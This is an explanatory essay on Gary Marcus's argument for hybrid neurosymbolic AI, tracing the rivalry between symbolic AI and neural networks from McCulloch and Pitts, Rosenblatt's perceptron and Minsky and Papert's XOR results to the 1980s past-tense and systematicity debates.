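# Gary Marcus's case for hybrid AI and the dispute between symbols and neural networks

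## What do the two sides disagree about, and what does Marcus claim?

Artificial intelligence has two old traditions. Symbolic AI, also called good old-fashioned AI, builds programs out of explicit rules, logic and structured representations. Connectionism uses networks of simple units, whose connection strengths change through learning, to build intelligent systems or explain the human mind. Today's chatbots and image recognisers come from the second tradition and run on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that reliable machine intelligence will need symbolic tools as well as neural networks. Many people who build neural networks disagree.

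Marcus was born in Baltimore in 1970 and earned his doctorate at MIT under the psychologist Steven Pinker, with a 1993 thesis on rules and exceptions in word inflection. He is now a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. In his first book, *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he tried to reconcile connectionism with the idea that the mind works by rules. He also founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in December 2016, and he then ran Uber's AI work for a few months. The public knows him mostly as a critic of large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn by predicting text and that underlie products such as ChatGPT.

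### A network that reads digits

A neural network consists of units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that may be positive or negative. Pinker and Alan Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), describe what a unit does. It multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of the connection that carries it, adds up the results, and puts the sum through a fixed function g, usually a threshold:

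output = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Suppose a unit receives the signals 1 and 0.5 over connections with weights 0.8 and −0.4. The weighted sum is 0.6, so the unit switches on if its threshold is 0.5.

A neural network consists of layers of units. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) describes a network that labels handwritten digits. Its input units represent the picture, with one unit per pixel, for example, and its ten output units represent the digits 0 to 9. Between them are one or more layers of hidden units, and a network with more of these layers is deeper.

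At the start the weights are usually random, so the answers are worthless. Training then runs in a loop. A program feeds in a picture of a 7 together with the right answer, which is 1 at the output unit for 7 and 0 at the other nine, and measures the error E, the gap between that target and what the network produced. An algorithm called backpropagation works from the output layer back towards the input and calculates, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly. Each weight then shifts a little in the direction that reduces the error:

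new w = old w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After training on enough pictures, the network labels most new digits correctly too. No one has programmed in the rule that a 7 has a bar across the top, and whatever the network has learned about 7s is spread across its weights.

Bigger networks learn in much the same way, but from much more data. The network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, which sorted photographs into about a thousand categories, had 60 million adjustable parameters and learned from roughly a million images. An LLM takes in text rather than the pixels that the digit network takes in, and its output units stand for pieces of text that might come next. The range of cases that a network's training examples come from is called the training distribution. Everyone agrees that networks can do well on new cases inside that range. A large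 part of the dispute is about how far outside it they can still do well.

### A rule that works for any number

*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) divides symbol manipulation into four elements, all found in the school equation y = x + 2. The letters x and y are variables, particular numbers such as 3 are instances, temporarily tying x to 3 is a binding, and addition is an operation over variables. The equation gives y = 5 when x is bound to 3 and y = 4,000,019 when x is bound to 4,000,017, even if nobody has ever tried that number before.

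Operations over variables are attractive because they don't depend on past experience. In *Relations between Variables*, the third chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus describes how a computer copies the value of one variable into another. The value is stored as a row of binary digits, and the machine treats every digit the same way, in parallel, so copying works as well for a new pattern as for a familiar one. Looking up an answer in a table is not an operation over variables, because the table covers only the entries somebody put there. Marcus thinks much of language is open-ended in the same way as copying. English speakers who have just met the verb "fax" can say "faxed", and they would have no trouble with the past tense of "outgorbachev".

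A programmer defines a function, while training approximates one from examples. Both methods have weaknesses. Marcus concedes that operations over variables explain nothing about learning, and that purely symbolic systems have often proved brittle. It is also very hard to write a rule that picks out every handwritten 7. In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he says that networks are good at learning but weak at generalization, and that symbolic systems are the reverse. Connectionists would dispute that networks generalize poorly. Even Pinker and Prince, who criticized connectionism, granted that some human performance generalizes by degrees from many remembered examples, and that standard symbolic models have trouble reproducing this.

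The word "symbol" causes some needless confusion. Under a loose definition, every neural network uses symbols, since an output unit that stands for the number 7 counts as a symbol. Marcus considers that a matter of definitions and asks instead what operations a system can carry out.

### Replace, implement or combine

The fact that brains consist of neurons doesn't settle the matter in favor of connectionism. Pinker and Prince point out that nobody can find rules in the circuit diagram of a digital computer either, even when the computer is running a program that proves theorems. What matters is how the parts work together, and here they separated two positions that had both been called "connectionism".

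Eliminative connectionism is the view that neural networks explain thought without implementing symbol manipulation. A rule such as "add -ed" is then at best a rough summary of what the network does. David Rumelhart and James McClelland drew this conclusion in 1986 from a network that learned English past tenses although none of its units or connections corresponded to a rule. Implementational connectionism is the view that neural networks are the hardware on which symbol manipulation runs. The rule is then an exact description of what the network does, just as a program exactly describes what a computer does. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn concluded that the standard arguments for connectionism are coherent only if read as arguments for this second view. Pinker and Prince allowed for a position in between, in which studying networks would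 lead to symbols and operations quite unlike those linguists had proposed.

A very small network shows that neural networks can implement rules. It has one input unit and one output unit, joined by a connection with a weight of 1. The output unit adds a constant 2 and has no threshold, so the network computes y = x + 2 for every value of x. Marcus argues more generally that networks that devote a single unit to each variable can, with some caveats, represent only rules of this sort, while networks that spread a variable over several units may or may not implement one. He adds that nobody, including himself, had explained this properly before. The question "Networks or rules?" is therefore badly put, because whether a network implements a rule has to be asked of each network separately.

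A third option is a hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system, which uses both neural networks and symbol manipulation, often as separate components. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats the effort to join the two traditions as a subfield of AI. Marcus, Pinker and colleagues proposed a hybrid account of the mind in 1992, with a rule for regular verbs and a network-like memory for irregular ones such as "went". In engineering, Marcus's favourite example is DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, in which neural networks evaluate positions while a conventional search algorithm tries out sequences of moves. Hybrids are compatible with the implementational view, because a brain could have some circuits of neurons that follow rules and others that handle association.

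"Eliminative" is a critic's word, so it calls for some caution. In *Cognitive Architecture*, the opening chapter of his 2001 book, Marcus gave up the labels "eliminative" and "implementational", partly because few of the people he was describing called themselves eliminative connectionists. He also objected that readers tended to put "mere" in front of "implementational", though he thought finding out how neurons carry out rules would be an enormous advance. By 2020 he was using both terms again.

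### Four claims that come apart

Debates about Marcus often treat his position as a single thesis, to accept or reject whole. It contains at least four:

1. The human mind manipulates symbols.
2. Robust AI needs symbol manipulation.
3. Some of the machinery for symbol manipulation must be innate, meaning present before any learning.
4. Scaling up deep learning alone will not reach general intelligence.

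The first is a claim in psychology, and experiments on people can provide evidence about it. Marcus often cites a 1999 study in which he and colleagues found that seven-month-old infants could pick up a pattern like ABB from a few syllables and recognise it in new ones. In *Cognitive Architecture* he divides the claim into three parts. He proposes that the mind represents relations between variables, builds nested structures that let it tell "the book on the table" from "the table on the book", and distinguishes individuals from kinds, such as Felix from cats in general. Any of these could be false while the others hold. He also says he cannot prove that the mind manipulates symbols, and can show only that the idea fits the facts and that the alternatives proposed so far do not.

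Whether AI needs symbols is an engineering question, and the truth about human minds wouldn't settle it, since a machine might become reliable by a route that evolution never took. Marcus himself wrote in 2018 that machines don't need to replicate the mind. He defines robust AI as a system that applies what it knows to a wide range of problems as flexibly and dependably as an ordinary adult, and he considers this a more modest goal than artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wants symbols because, he argues, much useful knowledge is abstract and symbol manipulation is the only known machinery that handles abstractions reliably. This argument rests on the lack of alternatives, so a new kind of network could overturn it. On the other side, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power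 have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge.

Marcus is more tentative about innateness. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) reports that the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun told him in a debate the year before that none of ten candidate structures, including operations over variables, had to be innate in an AI system. Marcus thinks LeCun is wrong but calls the matter "an open empirical question". Whether a structure must be innate is a separate question from whether robust AI needs it. A robust system might need variable binding, which assigns a value to a variable, but learn it entirely through training. Or variable binding might be impossible to learn from a blank start, but robust AI might not need it.

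The remaining issue is scaling, which means using more data, more computing power and larger networks. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) declared that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Vaishak Belle and Marcus, 2026) again argues against the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need". A researcher can share this doubt without seeing any use for symbols. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped pioneer backpropagation, said in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of it, but he had also once compared the pursuit of symbols in AI to belief in the luminiferous aether. Yoshua Bengio, another leader of the field, has conceded that current methods are weak beyond the training distribution, but he has looked for most of his remedies within deep learning.

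If a large enough network learned to bind variables, scaling would have worked, and Marcus would still be right that robust AI needs symbol manipulation. Good performance alone therefore cannot refute that claim; someone has to look inside the network to find out how it gets its answers. Marcus accepted this in 2001, when he wrote that whether a given network implements symbol manipulation is an empirical question and that both sides share the burden of proof.

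Much also depends on the word "alone". In a 2026 onstage interview, summarised by the software company Antithesis in *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he said that the big AI companies had quietly begun to add symbolic methods to their products, including Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code. If so, the success of those products does not show that scaling alone is enough, but it does not show that the symbolic parts were mainly responsible either. A critic may fairly ask which result Marcus would count as evidence against his view.

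None of the four claims implies giving up neural networks. Yet the introduction to a podcast from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*, says Marcus believes "we need to ditch LLMs and go back to the drawing board". In 2018, in the same paper that set out ten concerns about deep learning, he wrote "I don't think that we need to abandon deep learning". He wanted researchers to treat it as one tool among many, like a power screwdriver in a workshop that also needs hammers and wrenches. Two years later he added that a better learning method might eventually replace deep learning in the hybrid. In a later newsletter post, *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he still describes LLMs as a tool, efficient at pattern recognition where perfect results are not required, and wants something else for reasoning and planning.

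## How did symbolic AI and neural networks become rivals?

Symbolic AI and connectionism share an ancestor, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts (1943). Their simplified neuron either fires or stays silent, just as a statement in logic is either true or false. They could therefore use propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", to describe what any network of such neurons does, though networks with loops needed some extra machinery. Conversely, for any logical expression that meets certain conditions, there is a network that behaves as the expression describes. For example, a neuron with two incoming connections of weight 1 and a threshold of 2 fires only if both inputs fire, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 1, it computes "or".

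McCulloch and Pitts's neural networks of the 1940s did symbolic logic, so networks and logic were not yet opposed. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, treat that decade as a conservative date for the start of connectionism. McCulloch and Pitts offered no practical procedure for training their networks, so somebody had to work out the connections by hand.

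### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, supplied a procedure. His perceptron used neurons of much the same kind but made some of their connections adjustable. Mikel Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes the Mark 1 perceptron, a room-sized machine that Rosenblatt's group built in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. A "retina" of 400 light sensors fed 512 association units through fixed and largely random wiring. The association units fed eight response units, and small motors adjusted the weights of these last connections by turning potentiometers.

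To train it, a supervisor showed it a pattern and compared each response unit's output o (0 or 1) with the target t. Each weight then changed according to the signal v that its connection had carried:

change in w = η(t − o)v

If the unit stayed off when it should have fired, every connection that had carried a signal became stronger by η, the step size. If it fired when it should have stayed off, those connections became weaker, and if it answered correctly, nothing changed. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that this procedure will find a solution to a classification task in a finite number of steps, but only if some setting of the weights solves the task. Marvin Minsky of MIT, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, did not believe the theorem at first and later said he greatly admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

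The publicity started before the Mark 1 was finished. At a press event in Washington in July 1958, Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer. The perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field, and answered correctly 97 times out of 100. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he himself wrote in 1959 of a machine "capable of having original ideas".

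The perceptron had learned something modest. It classed two images as alike by how much they overlapped on the retina, so it could not recognise a square on the left as the same shape as a square on the right. Rosenblatt was open about this, and in 1962 he published a list of fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers of connections efficiently and how to get the machine to separate a figure from its background.

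### Symbols as a complete theory of intelligence

Minsky, John McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon took the digital computer as their model instead of the brain. They and their students wrote programs that proved theorems, played games and solved problems by transforming structures of symbols. They disagreed with Rosenblatt's method of specifying a network only loosely and studying what behavior emerged. They instead began with a precise description of the behavior and wrote a program to produce it. Minsky explained in 1968 that the field had also agreed to put off studying how machines acquire knowledge until it better understood how to represent and use it.

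Newell and Simon had been writing such programs for some twenty years when they stated the assumption behind them. A physical symbol system, as Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), define it, contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are structures made of symbols. It also contains processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use it to affect the object, or to behave in a way that depends on the object. If an expression designates a process, and the system can carry that process out, the system can interpret the expression. Their hypothesis reads:

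"A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

They used "necessary" to mean that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence. "General intelligent action" meant action of the same scope as human action, within some limits of speed and complexity. They presented this as an empirical claim that could be false.

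Implementational connectionism is compatible with Newell and Simon's hypothesis, but eliminative connectionism contradicts its claim that symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence. Marcus's position is weaker than Newell and Simon's, since he wants neural networks as well as symbols.

Their case for necessity was that human beings appeared to be symbol systems and that no other approach had been nearly as successful, as Rosenbloom (2023) explains in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*. Newell named neural nets among the approaches that symbolic AI had far outperformed. Rosenbloom thinks deep learning has since weakened both halves of the hypothesis, because networks now do better on many of the relevant problems and purely symbolic programs no longer look sufficient in practice. The earlier poor record of neural networks was thus part of the evidence for the symbolic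 theory, so it is important to know why that record was poor.

### Why one unit cannot compute XOR

Minsky and Rosenblatt had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and their arguments at conferences around 1960 drew spectators. Minsky had worked on neural networks himself. After the mathematician Seymour Papert came to MIT in 1963, he and Minsky set out to establish what perceptrons could and could not do. They published their book, *Perceptrons*, in 1969.

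The smallest example of the difficulty is the function XOR, or "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least its threshold θ. To compute XOR it must satisfy four conditions:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

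Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so w₁ + w₂ must also be greater than θ. But the last condition requires this sum to be less than θ. No choice of weights and threshold can satisfy both requirements, so training cannot find one.

The same thing can be shown by drawing the four input pairs as the corners of a square. A threshold unit fires only for the points on one side of a straight line, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

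A second layer solves the problem. Two hidden units each receive both inputs with weights of 1. Unit h₁ has a threshold of 0.5 and computes "or", while h₂ has a threshold of 1.5 and computes "and". The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives h₁ with weight 1 and h₂ with weight −1.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
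| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This was already known in 1969. Olazaran points to a 1961 review in which J. K. Hawkins used XOR to show the limits of single-layer networks and noted that networks with more layers can compute any logical function. But nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers, Hawkins wrote. Rosenblatt's rule needs a target for each unit it trains, and a supervisor who knows that the final output should be 1 still doesn't know what the intermediate units h₁ and h₂ should have produced.

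### What *Perceptrons* proved and what it guessed

Rosenblatt's machine could compute XOR if one of its fixed association units happened to compute "and", because that unit could serve as h₂. Popular accounts often stop at XOR, but Minsky and Papert went further and asked how many points the association units would have to cover as the picture grew. XOR is the two-point case of parity, which is the question of whether an odd number of points is lit. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit takes input from every point on the retina. They also proved that no fixed limit on the number of points per unit will let perceptrons decide, on retinas of every size, whether a figure is in one piece. A perceptron is meant to classify a picture by adding up many small pieces of local evidence, and that method fails for these tasks.

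Papert (1988) says in *One AI or Many?* that more than half of the book consists of findings favorable to perceptrons, and that a small perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares.

All these theorems concern machines with one layer of adjustable connections. Minsky and Papert had only an opinion about many-layered machines. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, they state their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and call confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. They allowed that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem for such machines. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls their judgment "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". In a recorded interview, Minsky dismissed as a "false rumor" the belief that a different training method had overcome the limits he and Papert found. Their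 theorems still hold for the machines they describe, but many-layered networks now underlie nearly all of AI, so the extension was not sterile. Readers who took the guess for a theorem accepted a claim that was both unproven and wrong.

### Did the book kill neural network research?

Olazaran, who interviewed several of the participants in 1989, found that the leading American neural network projects were in serious trouble by the mid-1960s. That doesn't fit well with the usual account, which blames the field's decline on Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had its own learning rule and machines, but it could not find a good way to train several layers, and it moved on to adaptive filters and antennas, where its methods worked. Widrow even changed what "adaline", the name of his artificial neuron, stood for, from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive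 linear element". At Stanford Research Institute, Charles Rosen and his colleagues gave up their neural network machine, Minos, and switched to symbolic robotics.

Minsky had been making many of the book's arguments since the late 1950s, however, and he and Papert had published part of the mathematics in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967). The early network researchers Olazaran interviewed said that this criticism had hurt them well before 1969. Rosen told him that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business".

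Money also contributed to the rivalry. The Defense Department, mainly through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), provided about 75 percent of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964, according to figures Olazaran takes from the sociologist James Fleck. ARPA concentrated its money, and with it the scarce computers, in a few symbolic AI centers. The Stanford Research Institute group had no computer for simulations until 1964, late in its project. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 the network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" and didn't seem to be getting anywhere. He said that he and Papert then tried to work out what the machines could do. Papert has also said that the waste of funding was one of their motives. Marshall Yovits, who had been responsible for Rosenblatt's funding at the Office of Naval Research, complained that people at MIT attacked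 Rosenblatt and criticized the office for supporting him.

Olazaran interprets this history through a theory of how scientific controversies end. He argues that scientists can in principle dispute any result forever, because they can always challenge an assumption or read the evidence differently. He calls this interpretative flexibility. In practice, a controversy closes when one side has gathered so many allies and resources that the other can no longer contest its reading. On this view, the winners' technical superiority results from the closure and so cannot explain it. The theory also treats Minsky and Papert's years of mathematics as a form of rhetoric, stronger than insults at conferences because answering it took a great deal of work.

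This goes too far as a claim about the theorems, because no coalition, however well funded, could have found weights that satisfy the four conditions for XOR. It also understates the lack of a good learning rule for hidden units, a problem that Rosenblatt, Widrow and Hawkins all recognised. But Olazaran has a good case about the step from "one layer cannot do this" to "neural networks are a dead end", which no theorem established. Rosenblatt had described the machine's main weaknesses in 1962 and treated them as a research agenda, while his critics took much the same weaknesses as grounds for stopping.

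### How an official history formed

In a 1996 article in *Social Studies of Science*, Olazaran describes the "official" interpretation of the debate, in which Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks had no future and that researchers had to abandon them. Researchers closer to the work had read the results in more than one way. Olazaran attributes the official interpretation to the growth of symbolic AI into an institution that had its own authorities and way of allocating resources, and that had to justify itself. He argues that once the winning side's reading is accepted, the losing side's position weakens over time.

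The official version had practical effects. A pattern-recognition researcher writing on the site 37steps recalls that for almost 25 years anyone who presented work on multilayer perceptrons could expect the question "didn't you read Minsky and Papert?" He adds that engineers had good alternatives and were glad of a reason to avoid a complicated subject, which suggests that they stayed away as much for convenience as out of deference to Minsky and Papert. The story was also exaggerated. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) reports the common belief that the book led to "a decade-and-a-half absence of AI research", but symbolic AI was well supported for much of that time.

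After neural networks revived in the second half of the 1980s, researchers rewrote the field's history with Papert as a villain. He retold their version as a fairy tale in which symbolic AI is jealous that her sister Snow White, who stands for neural networks, has access to "Lord DARPA" (ARPA under its later name). She sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill Snow White, but they bring back a pig's heart, which stands for their proof that covered only one-layer networks. Papert admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind the research, but wrote that he and Minsky had wanted to understand Snow White, not to kill her.

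Papert was not persuaded by the revival of neural networks. One of its showpieces was a small network that learned XOR, and he pointed out that it had needed 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle. He and Minsky warned that nobody had shown that such methods would work on problems of realistic size. The image-sorting network of 2012 showed that this warning was wrong as a general forecast. Papert also doubted that better computers explained the comeback, because he said the influential demonstrations of the 1980s could easily have run on the machines of 1970. If he was right, slow hardware does not explain the lost years, but the lack of a learning method might, as might a shortage of people willing to look for one.

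Papert blamed the book's reception on a habit he saw in both camps, the search for one mechanism that would explain all of intelligence. Newell thought the rules of a single kind of program could express all knowledge, while the connectionists were confident that networks would provide the universal mechanism. Because researchers wanted to judge whole classes of machine, they took a proof that perceptrons were bad at some tasks as proof that neural networks were bad in general. Papert expected neither side to win and wanted researchers to ask which tasks each kind of machine was good for.

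## What did the arguments over language in the 1980s and 1990s establish?

Backpropagation, the missing learning method, reached a wide audience in 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that it could train hidden units, even though these have no targets of their own. In the same year Rumelhart, McClelland and their collaborators published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes of network models of the mind. McClelland (1988) credits the computer scientist Jerome Feldman with introducing the term "connectionist models" for the revived approach earlier in the decade.

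The chapter on English verbs caused the longest argument. Its network had a single layer of adjustable connections and learned by Rosenblatt's rule rather than backpropagation, so it was close to the kind of machine Minsky and Papert had analysed.

### A past-tense network without rules

English-speaking children often start with correct irregular forms such as "went", later say "goed" as well, and eventually drop the error. They also add "-ed" to verbs invented by experimenters, turning "rick" into "ricked". Because children don't hear "goed" or "ricked" from adults, many psychologists concluded that children had learned a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland offered a different explanation in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*. They compared language to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular structure, but the forces that shape the wax don't contain that rule.

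Rumelhart and McClelland's network had to turn the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. Words vary in length but a network has a fixed number of input units, so they broke each word into overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" consists of #kA, kAm and Am#, where A is the vowel and # marks the edge of the word. One unit for every possible triple would have required about two billion connections, so they described each sound by a few phonetic features, such as whether it is a vowel, and let each unit stand for a triple of features. The triple kAm switches on sixteen units, one of which stands for a vowel between two interrupted consonants. The network had 460 units for the verb and 460 for its past tense, with 211,600 connections between them. To encourage generalization, they also switched on many units that almost matched the word.

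An output unit added up its weighted inputs (net), compared the sum with its threshold θ, and fired with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T))

where T sets the amount of randomness.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran through all 420 another 190 times. As soon as the new verbs came in, the network got worse at the irregular verbs it had already learned. For about twenty passes its output favored forms like "gived" over forms like "gave", and then it slowly recovered. Psychologists had reported the same U-shaped curve in children.

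A toy network with eight input and eight output units shows why this happens. The input units form three groups (1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 8), and each input pattern switches on one unit in each group, which gives eighteen patterns. The regular output keeps the first two units and swaps 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The one exception, 1-4-7, stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on these two examples, and it got each output unit right about 90 percent of the time. They then trained it on all eighteen patterns. After ten rounds it was swapping the 7 in the exception too, because the seventeen regular patterns had adjusted the shared connections to favor the swap. After 500 rounds, the connections from units 1 and 4 had become strong enough to preserve the exception.

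Rumelhart and McClelland tested the full network on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. It set over 90 percent of the output features correctly. It also extended some irregular patterns, producing "wept" as a candidate for "weep" and "clung" for "cling". For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct form was the only one strong enough to count as a response, and for another 12 it was one of two or three. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child "need not figure out what the rules are", or even that there are any.

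### "Membled"

Pinker and Prince called the model a tour de force, but they counted 24 of the 72 new regular verbs as failures. For six of them, including "jump" and "soak", the network produced no form strongly enough to count. For others it produced errors such as "typeded", "squakt" for "squat" and "membled" for "mail". This count is harsh, because the correct forms of twelve of the 24 verbs, including "mail", had also passed the threshold. The network's success rate was therefore between 67 and 83 percent, depending on whether those twelve count as failures. Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that young children in a classic experiment gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51 percent of the time. Pinker and Prince answered that such experiments underestimate children, and that children grow into adults who have no trouble with "jump".

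They attributed the failures to the network's lack of a variable that could stand for any stem, whatever it sounded like. The network had only learned links between particular sound features, so it might produce no clear output for a verb with an unfamiliar mix of features.

Several of their objections concern the encoding. Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight), which break down into the same set of triples, so the network could not distinguish them. It could also learn to reverse a word, turning "brag" into "garb", as easily as to copy it, though no human language forms words by reversal. A better encoding of sound might fix these faults, but it would not help with "high-stick", a hockey term for hitting someone with a raised stick. The past tense of "stick" is "stuck", but that of "high-stick" is "high-sticked", because English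 speakers treat verbs made from nouns as regular. A network that receives only the sound of a verb has no information about whether the verb was made from a noun.

Pinker and Prince also blamed the network's U-shaped curve on its training schedule, in which the share of regular verbs jumped from 20 to 80 percent just as the errors began. In samples of four children's speech, they found that about half the verbs were regular at every stage. They also sketched a rule-learning program in which rules gain strength with each verb that fits them and compete to produce the answer. This program could also get a verb right at first and overregularize it later. That weakens the case for the network, but it also means the U-shaped curve by itself is poor evidence for either theory.

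None of this proved that networks cannot learn the past tense. Pinker and Prince wrote in a letter to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad that they had never claimed that, and that their concern was how people do it. Prince and Pinker (1988) argued that connectionists had to choose between simple networks, which make testable predictions and explain some things but not others, and networks so general that they explain nothing until somebody says which rules they implement.

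### Marcus counts "goed"

Marcus entered the dispute as Pinker's doctoral student. For *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), he, Pinker and their colleagues went through 11,521 irregular past-tense forms in the recorded everyday speech of 83 children. They measured how often a child who was using a past tense of an irregular verb got it wrong by adding "-ed":

error rate = overregularized forms / (overregularized forms + correct irregular forms)

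The median was 2.5 percent, which is low for such a well-known error. The rate stayed roughly constant from age two into the school years, although a long period of correct use came before the first mistake.

*Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990), an earlier version of the study, gives figures for individual children. Adam and Sarah, two of the most studied children in the field, had overregularization rates of 2 and 3 percent. A boy called Abe had by far the highest rate, 23 percent. He said "went" 113 times, "goed" 53 times and "wented" 4 times, so he got the past tense of "go" wrong about a third of the time.

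If Rumelhart and McClelland were right, errors should rise when regular verbs become more common in what children hear or know. Marcus and his colleagues found no such relation. Errors began at about the time children stopped saying things like "Yesterday I walk" and started marking the past tense reliably. Children also made fewer errors on irregular forms that their parents used often.

According to the study, children store irregular forms in memory and also have a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb. Remembering "held" blocks the rule, but if memory fails, the rule applies and the child says "holded". Adults can make the same error with "shend", an old verb meaning "to shame". Most would guess that the past tense is "shended" because they have never heard the correct form, "shent". A child who has heard "held" only a few times is in a similar position.

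This was Marcus's first hybrid model, combining a rule with a memory. The rule works on a variable, the stem, and treats every stem alike. The memory behaves like a neural network, because similar pairs such as "sting–stung" and "cling–clung" strengthen each other. In *Words and Rules*, Pinker thanks Marcus as a collaborator and extends the same division to language in general, with associative memory for words and symbol-manipulating rules for grammar.

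The direct evidence for two separate mechanisms was weaker than the evidence against the 1986 network. If only irregular verbs are stored in an associative memory, children should make fewer errors on an irregular verb that resembles other irregular verbs, but no more errors on one that resembles regular verbs. Marcus and colleagues found this pattern in 1990, but the protective effect was tiny, with an average correlation of −0.08 across ten children. The average correlation for similar regular verbs was 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero. Compound words provide better evidence. In an experiment by Peter Gordon, children made up words like "mice-eater" but never "rats-eater", and even those who said "mouses" avoided "mouses-eater". A theory with separate mechanisms for regular and irregular forms can explain why only irregular plurals go into compounds.

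In *More overregularizations after all* (2000), Michael Maratsos disputed the low error rates. He argued that the overall rate would be low for most children even if they treated "goed" as a real alternative to "went", and he found substantial periods of overregularization in Abe, Adam and Sarah. An overall rate can hide frequent errors on rare verbs. Abe got "say" wrong 3 times out of 280 and "draw" wrong 6 times out of 7, which gives a combined error rate of about 3 percent. Marcus and his colleagues knew of this problem and checked individual verbs where they had enough data, but they seldom had enough for rare verbs.

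They also conceded that somebody might build a single network that matched children's errors. In their view, the explanation would then be the design choices that made the network switch between memorizing and generalizing, since networks in general can be made to do either.

### If you can think that John loves Mary

The volume of the journal *Cognition* that carried Pinker and Prince's critique also carried a broader attack. Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with thought in general, and their argument didn't depend on the faults of any one model. Its main part runs as follows:

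1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. Symbolic theories explain this. The two thoughts consist of the same symbols in a different arrangement, so a mind that can build one has what it needs to build the other.
3. Connectionist theories do not explain it. If a separate unit stands for each thought, a designer can just as easily build a network that has one unit and lacks the other.
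4. A theory of the mind's basic design has to explain why thought is systematic, and not merely allow it to be.
5. Therefore connectionism fails as a theory of the mind's basic design, unless its networks implement a symbol system.

McLaughlin (2009) describes the resulting dilemma for connectionism in *Systematicity redux*. Connectionism is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, and if it does so by implementing a language of thought (a system of mental symbols with a grammar), it is not an alternative to that language.

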